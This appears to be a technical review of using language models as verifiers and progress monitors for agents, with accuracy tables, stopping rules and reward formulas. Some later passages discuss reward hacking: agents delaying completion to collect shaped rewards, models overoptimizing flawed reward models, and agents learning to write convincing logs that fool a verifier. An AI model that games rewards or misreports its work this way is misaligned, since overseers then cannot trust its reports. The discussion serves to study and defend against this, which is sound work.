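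Differences in solver accuracy complicate the comparison between families. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. When a strong model judges itself, the solver is also strong, but some of the solvers it judges from other families are much weaker and have more to gain. The pattern in wrongly approved answers doesn't depend on this limit in the same way, so it is better evidence that models share blind spots with other models in their family.

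Verification helped most with math, Sudoku and logic problems, where checking an answer can be easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, because a verifier can't check a fact it hasn't learned. Agent tasks contain both kinds of question. A verifier can check that a file has the required columns, but judging whether a command was safe may require knowledge of what a particular version of a program does.

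Even different verifiers make correlated errors, so averaging their scores helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of *K* verifiers have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) independent verifiers. Three verifiers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones if the correlation is 0.6, and to 2.5 if it is 0.1. Using a verifier from a different model family may lower the correlation, but it doesn't guarantee a good judge. In the study by Andrade and colleagues, GPT-4.1 missed 36% of the failures even though the agents came from other model families.

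### Running tests

Running a test shows what the finished program does, which the trajectory may not reveal. In the R2E-Gym experiments, adding such tests to the verifier's scores improved selection.

Verifier scores are still useful after the tests have run. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that R2E-Gym and a later open coding agent, DeepSWE-Preview, use to choose among as many as 16 attempts. A verifier scores every trajectory and keeps the best half. The system then runs the project's existing tests, then tests a model wrote for the issue, and uses the verifier's score to choose among the attempts that remain. An expected score on a finer scale could replace the R2E-Gym verifier's probability of "YES", and would matter most when several attempts pass the same tests.

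With DeepSWE-Preview, this procedure used about 1,035,000 tokens per issue to verify 16 attempts. The verifier used 827,000 of them, and writing the tests used most of the rest. The count leaves out the time and computing power needed to run the tests.

### Verifiers that use tools

A model can also run checks while it judges. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a verifier for math problems, called Agentic Verifier. One agent follows the solution from the premises to the conclusion, and another works backwards from the answer to check that the answer meets every condition in the problem. Each agent plans its checks, can run Python code to carry them out, and ends with "True" or "False".

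In one example, a solution gave the number of ways to choose three items from 34 as 5,884. A verifier that only reasoned in text repeated the mistake and approved the solution. Agentic Verifier calculated the correct value, 5,984, and rejected the solution. If the text verifier makes this mistake in most of its runs, averaging them won't correct it.

The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, to do these checks and used it to choose among up to 128 solutions:

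| Verifier, on MATH500 | 32 solutions | 64 solutions | 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, text only | 53.0% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking, text only | 70.0% | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| Agentic Verifier, Qwen3-4B | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% |

Only Agentic Verifier kept improving as the pool of solutions grew. A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that the verifier mistakenly scores highly, and a selector that takes the highest score will pick them. Agentic Verifier's advantage over Qwen3-4B with thinking may come partly from the training rather than the tools. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, a trained scorer that judges each step of a solution did better than Agentic Verifier, at 95.4% against 93.3% with 128 solutions.

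Agentic Verifier runs its checks and then ranks solutions by the probability of "True", so finding evidence is compatible with using the score distribution. The probabilities may matter less after a decisive check, though. Once a Python check has shown that a number is wrong, the model should put little probability on "True".

### Scorers that read hidden states

LatentSift uses hidden states, the internal activations that the agent's model computes as it works. Han and colleagues stored these states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training attempts for each agent. For each step of a new attempt, LatentSift measures whether the agent's reasoning, tool calls and the output it received are closer to the stored successes or the stored failures. It gives later steps more weight, ranks the attempts and combines this ranking with one from a small trained scorer. The top half of the combined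 ranking goes on to the tests.

When LatentSift replaced the verifier's first reading of all 16 DeepSWE-Preview attempts, the share of issues solved on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 59.26% to 60.06%, or four more issues out of 500. That difference is too small to show that selection improved, but total verification tokens fell by 62%, to 392,000 per issue. Among issues with at least one correct attempt, LatentSift kept a correct one 97.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the language-model verifier and 93.2% for a random choice of half the attempts.

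These states add a record of the model's internal activity during earlier successes and failures. They don't show whether the new program works, and they come from the same model that made any mistake. On another agent, R2E-Gym's, simply keeping the attempts with the fewest steps solved 47.60% of the issues, close to LatentSift's 47.73%. This rule compared less well with LatentSift on DeepSWE-Preview, where it solved 58.39%.

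A developer could put such a filter in front of LLM-as-a-Verifier. Cutting the pool from 16 attempts to 8 would reduce a full round robin from 120 comparisons to 28, and the remaining comparisons could still use expected scores. But the filter needs access to the agent's hidden states, so it can't work with GPT-5.5 or any other closed model.

### When there is no test to run

Kwok and colleagues address the shortage of evidence with a set of separate criteria, which improved accuracy slightly. An agent's log already contains test results and error messages, and a specific question about signs of failure points the verifier to them. Self-grounded verification supports the general idea, since it also made a verifier more critical without giving it new facts.

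However, asking separate questions cannot recover a fact missing from the log. If an agent reports a total from the wrong spreadsheet and never opens the right one, the output may have the correct format and the log may contain no errors. The same model answers every question, so a misunderstanding of the task can affect all three scores.

They also argue that many tasks have no test to run. No simple program can decide whether a phone case is opaque enough, and it can be just as hard to write a rule for judging a robot's progress in a video or an agent's use of a medical guideline. Even the tests that benchmark developers write with full access to the system can be poor. Andrade and colleagues checked VisualWebArena's original scripts against human judgements and found that the scripts accepted only 58% of the successful attempts, a figure that rose to 92% after repairs. A developer who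 replaces a verifier with an automatic test may therefore trade one shared error for another, because a faulty script rejects the same correct work every time it runs.

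## Scoring unfinished work for monitoring and training

An automatic test usually can't run until the agent has finished. A verifier can score a trajectory at any point, so a developer could use the score to spot a run that is going wrong, or to reward a model in training for the actions that helped. For both purposes, the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

### From a partial trajectory to a progress score

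To score unfinished work, the system gives the verifier only the part of the trajectory up to some step, called a prefix. The progress score is the expected score for the prefix, mapped to the range from 0 to 1 as before. Computing it after every step produces a curve.

Kwok and colleagues show two such curves for a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent has to run a model that recognizes handwritten digits. In the successful run, the score rose throughout as the agent read the model's code, installed a compiler and a compact version of a software library, corrected a setting and finished. In the failed run, the score stayed low as the agent installed a large package it didn't need, filled the disk and hit a compilation error.

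To summarize many curves, they use Value-Order Correlation (VOC), which Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, introduced for robot videos. It is the Spearman correlation between the order of the steps and the order of their scores. A run has a VOC of 1 if every step scores higher than the one before, and −1 if every step scores lower. Here are two invented runs of five steps:

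| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.9 |

In both runs, steps 2 and 3 are each one rank out of place, so the VOC is 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9. Run B's scores show almost no progress, but VOC doesn't measure the size of the changes in score.

### Progress or elapsed steps

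On Terminal-Bench V2, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, the average VOC was 0.848 for successful runs and 0.769 for failed ones. The scores therefore usually rose on failed runs too, although they may have risen less, as in run B. Kwok and colleagues describe the scores as "largely flat" on runs that stall or drift toward failure, but flat scores with random variation would have a VOC near 0.

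Some of that rise can be justified on failed runs, since even the failed attempt at the slow-query task produced a faster query. But a score may also rise because the trajectory is getting longer and looks more like a finished one. A counter that adds one at each step has a VOC of exactly 1 on every run, successful or failed. A high VOC on successful runs is therefore weak evidence that the score tracks progress, unless the VOC is much lower on runs that make no progress.

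Ma and colleagues ran into this problem with robot videos. When they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames in order and asked how complete the task was at each one, it tended to give steadily rising values however good the run was. They therefore shuffled the frames, keeping only the first in place as a starting point, so that the model had to judge each frame by its content. They also expected poor runs to have a low VOC, because a robot that keeps retrying returns to similar positions.

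The gap of 0.079 between the average VOC of successful and failed Terminal-Bench runs is small by that standard. The averages have margins of error of 0.012 and 0.016. Assuming roughly normal spreads, a randomly chosen successful run would have a higher VOC than a randomly chosen failed one only about 57% of the time if those margins are standard errors, or about 64% if they are 95% intervals.

A developer can't compute a run's final VOC until the run is over, so a live monitor would have to use the level of the score, for example by comparing a run's score at step 10 with the scores of earlier successful runs at the same step. The digit-recognition example suggests that this could work, but it is only one pair of runs, and Kwok and colleagues give no figures for how early or how reliably a low score predicts failure. They also call the score a "calibrated estimator of task progress", but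 a rank correlation can't establish that the score is calibrated.

TurboAgent is a monitor that sits between a coding agent such as Claude Code and the model provider. It displays the verifier's scores during a run so that a developer can pause the agent or undo its changes. This can be expensive. For a run of 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, about the SWE-Gym average for successful attempts, scoring the transcript once after each turn means reading about 190,000 tokens in total, although providers often charge less for repeated text.

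### TOPReward and robot videos

The robotics comparison looks much stronger. Kwok and colleagues measured VOC on 500 robot videos, reading the verifier's distribution five times for each score:

| Method | VOC |
|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.966 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.877 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.780 |
| TOPReward, Qwen 3.6 | 0.565 |

TOPReward also reads token probabilities and needs no training. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that open video models understand robot videos better than the numbers they write would suggest. Their prompt shows the video up to some point, states that it shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability of one token:

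*r*ₜ = log *P*("True")

As with other two-word verdicts, this leaves little room for degrees of progress once the model favors "True". Suppose the logit for "True" exceeds the logit for "False" by some margin, and other tokens are negligible:

| Margin | *P*("True") | log *P*("True") |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | −0.000006 |

The margin triples, but the probability hardly changes. Taking the logarithm doesn't help, because it spreads out probabilities near 0 and leaves those near 1 bunched together. Exact arithmetic preserves the order of the scores, but rounding can turn such small differences into ties.

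Kwok and colleagues attribute TOPReward's low VOC to this kind of saturation, but reading "True" doesn't always cause it. When Chen and colleagues tested 150 complete, successful videos, the average score was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.19. With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward had a VOC of 0.942 on Chen and colleagues' own benchmark and 0.874 on a collection of 33 public robot datasets. Robometer-4B had a lower VOC on both (0.858 and 0.838), whereas Kwok and colleagues found it well ahead of TOPReward.

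The prompt format may explain the reversal. Chen and colleagues omit the chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. When they added it, Qwen3-VL-8B's average VOC on three robot datasets fell from 0.945 to 0.500. If Kwok's team used a chat template, that could account for much of the gap between 0.565 and TOPReward's own results. This is a guess, since Kwok's team used a different model and different videos, but the 0.565 is poor evidence that a rating scale works better than a single word.

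Chen and colleagues also paired the same 150 videos with instructions from other tasks, and the average score fell from −1.68 to −5.04. A step counter would have scored the videos the same under either instruction, so the scores depended on the robot's task as well as on how much of the video had passed. LLM-as-a-Verifier includes no such test for its 0.966, but its accuracy at choosing between two videos with the same instruction suggests that its scores reflect more than elapsed time.

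### Deciding when to stop a run

A developer who wants to stop bad runs early needs a rule for how low a score must fall. If the rule is to stop whenever the score drops below a fixed value, each additional check raises the chance of stopping a good run. For example, if a good run has a 5% chance of a misleadingly low score at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 40% chance of being stopped within ten checks.

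*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns any sequence of verifier scores into a stopping rule that limits false alarms over the whole run. The developer first collects finished runs with their scores and outcomes, and splits them into two sets.

The first set trains a simple classifier for each step, which estimates the chance of success, *g*, from all the scores so far. If π is the overall success rate, the system computes a ratio:

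*M* = ((1 − *g*) / *g*) × (π / (1 − π))

The ratio *M* estimates how much more common such a sequence of scores is among failed runs than among successful ones. If half of all runs succeed and the classifier gives this run a 20% chance of success, *M* is 4.

The system uses the second set to choose a limit for the ratio *M*. For each successful run in the set, it records the highest ratio the run reached at any step, which accounts for the repeated checks. It then sets the limit so that, with a safety margin for the limited sample, the share of successful runs that ever exceed it is no higher than the chosen false-alarm rate. The system stops a new run as soon as its ratio passes the limit. With the paper's settings and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the rule never stops a run unless the second set contains at least 49 successful runs.

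This method also accounts for scores that rise simply because a run has gone on longer. The classifier compares each run with others at the same step, so a rise common to successful and failed runs is not a reason to stop.

On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, the results were:

| Stopping rule | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
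| Verifier's score below a fixed value | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, limit set from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The fixed value broke the limit. Setting the limit from successful runs solved this but missed most failures when the system used only the latest score. Using the whole sequence of scores caught more than twice as many, but few developers would accept losing 31% of their good runs.

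The savings are less impressive. On the MATH benchmark, stopping runs early reduced the agent's accuracy from 57% to 49%, or 86% of its original level, while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 14% of the problems at random would, on average, keep the same 86% of the accuracy and use 86% of the tokens. In the best case Sadhuka and colleagues report, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens. As future work, they suggest using the saved tokens for new attempts, which might make early stopping more useful.

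They tested probabilities that Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote as text, and a trained model that rates reasoning steps, but not LLM-as-a-Verifier. Expected scores could be a better input because they reflect small changes that written ratings miss. The guarantee depends on new runs resembling those used to set the limit, so a developer who changes the agent, the verifier or the kind of task has to collect new runs and set the limit again.

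### Rewards for robots and for math

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them. Often the reward is sparse, meaning it comes only at the end, for success. A robot that carries a bottle to a basket and drops it just outside gets no reward, the same as one that never moved. Even after a success, the algorithm has to work out which of many actions led to it. This is called the credit assignment problem. A dense reward gives some feedback at every step.

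Kwok and colleagues tested progress scores as a dense reward on one simulated task from LIBERO, a set of robot benchmarks. The robot's controller was π₀, a model that turns images and an instruction into movements. They trained it with a form of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past attempts and learns from them which actions lead to more reward. After each attempt, Qwen 3.6 35B scored 10 frames for how complete the task was, with three repeats, and the system added the scores to the stored rewards:

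*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ(environment) + λ × ρₜ

Here ρₜ is the progress score at step *t* and λ is its weight, set to 1. Averaged over five training runs with different random seeds, the controller reached success rates between 20% and 60% in about 1.8 times fewer steps than with the sparse reward alone. Its final success rate was 76%, compared with 69%.

By default, the system added progress scores only to successful attempts. The robot that drops the bottle beside the basket therefore still gets no extra reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether progress scores help a robot learn from near misses. The scores also increased the reward for every success, and that alone might explain any faster learning. Adding a plain step count to successful attempts would have been a useful control, especially since the verifier apparently saw the frames in order, which misled Gemini 1.5 Pro.

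By contrast, *SRPO* (2025), also tested on LIBERO, rewards failed attempts according to how closely they resemble successful ones from the same batch. It gives one reward for the whole attempt, on the grounds that detailed, hand-designed rewards for each step can lead to worse behavior.

For math, Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to each problem and favors those with above-average rewards. If all the answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The verifier can still rank their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so with the pivot tournament in groups of 16, and the system added the result to each answer's reward:

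*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ(correct) + *r*ᵢ(format) + β × *r*ᵢ(reasoning)

They converted the reasoning scores to standard deviations from the group's average and set β to 0.1. If a correct answer gets one point, no wrong answer can score higher than it, because two scores among 16 can differ by at most about 5.7 standard deviations, or 0.57 points after multiplying by β. In a group with no correct answer, however, the verifier has much more influence. The original GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the 0.1 in such a group, so the verifier's scores alone would determine which answers to reinforce.

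The gain was small, with the model reaching the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps over three seeds. Each step used 64 groups of 16 answers, and even a tournament with one pivot needs 29 comparisons per group, so judging every group once takes about 1,860 verifier calls per step. Training with the verifier may therefore have used more compute overall, despite needing fewer steps.

### When waiting pays more than finishing

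The robot formula adds the progress score again at every step, so an agent can collect more reward by staying near the goal. Suppose an agent is one move from finishing and has a progress score of 0.9. Finishing earns 1 point and ends the attempt, and the agent has 10 steps left. Each step's delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, a common setting. The total value of each choice is then:

| Agent's choice | Reward for finishing only | Progress score added at each step | Change in progress score added |
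|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Wait nine steps, then finish | 0.91 | 9.61 | 0.01 |
| Never finish | 0.00 | 8.61 | −0.90 |

When the progress score is added at each step, an agent that waits until the last moment to finish earns almost five times as much reward as one that finishes immediately, and an agent that never finishes earns more than four times as much. Adding scores only to successful attempts removes the reward for never finishing, but still rewards waiting.

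The last column uses potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Instead of the score itself, the agent receives its change:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is the progress score and γ is the discount, set here to 0.99. Over a whole attempt, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first cancel. If Φ counts as zero once the attempt ends, every choice loses the same 0.9 points, so the best choice stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this holds in general, but adding the score at each step does not guarantee it.

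Kwok and colleagues don't give the details needed to tell whether LIBERO's robot had a reason to wait, such as the size of the environment's reward and whether an attempt ends on success. The robot's success rate rose, so it was still finishing tasks, but it may have taken longer. A developer could avoid this risk by rewarding changes in the progress score. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* builds its robot rewards this way, and *Rewarding Progress* argues that the reward for a reasoning step should also measure a change. Chen and colleagues use changes in the TOPReward score to decide how much weight each step of a human demonstration should get in training. With 10 trials per task, this improved on ordinary imitation in all six real-robot tasks, by between 0.66 and 3 points out of 10.

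The guarantee for potential-based shaping assumes that the score depends only on the agent's current state. If the verifier is given frames from the whole attempt at once, its score for an early frame may depend on what the robot did later, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

### Training against an imperfect verifier

Even a well-designed formula rewards the verifier's mistakes. When the verifier selects from a fixed pool, a mistake leads to one bad choice, but in training, the model gradually produces more of whatever the verifier overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They treated one large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then optimized a language model's outputs against the imitations. At first both scores rose, but with further optimization the imitation's score kept rising while the true score fell. The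 two scores diverged less with larger imitations trained on more data.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, 2026) reports a similar divergence in GRPO training. Directly optimizing the combined scores from a model that rates each reasoning step raised those scores, but the verifier's scores, the more reliable signal in that work, stayed flat. VeriGate uses the step scores to fill in missing feedback but not to override the verifier.

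The reported gains for LLM-as-a-Verifier don't have this problem, because Kwok and colleagues measured success using the simulator and correct answers instead of the verifier's own scores. Both experiments also kept a separate reward for real success. But the experiments covered only one robot task and math answers of at most 512 tokens, and longer training could still expose weaknesses in the verifier.

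Kwok and colleagues say their experiments cover only single-turn settings, and they leave multi-turn training, with rewards at each step of a long agent task, to future work. Such tasks would give a model more ways to raise its score without doing better work. Verifiers already tend to approve flawed attempts, and the R2E-Gym verifier could focus on an agent's stated thoughts and give too little weight to its code. An agent trained on such scores could learn to write a more convincing log.
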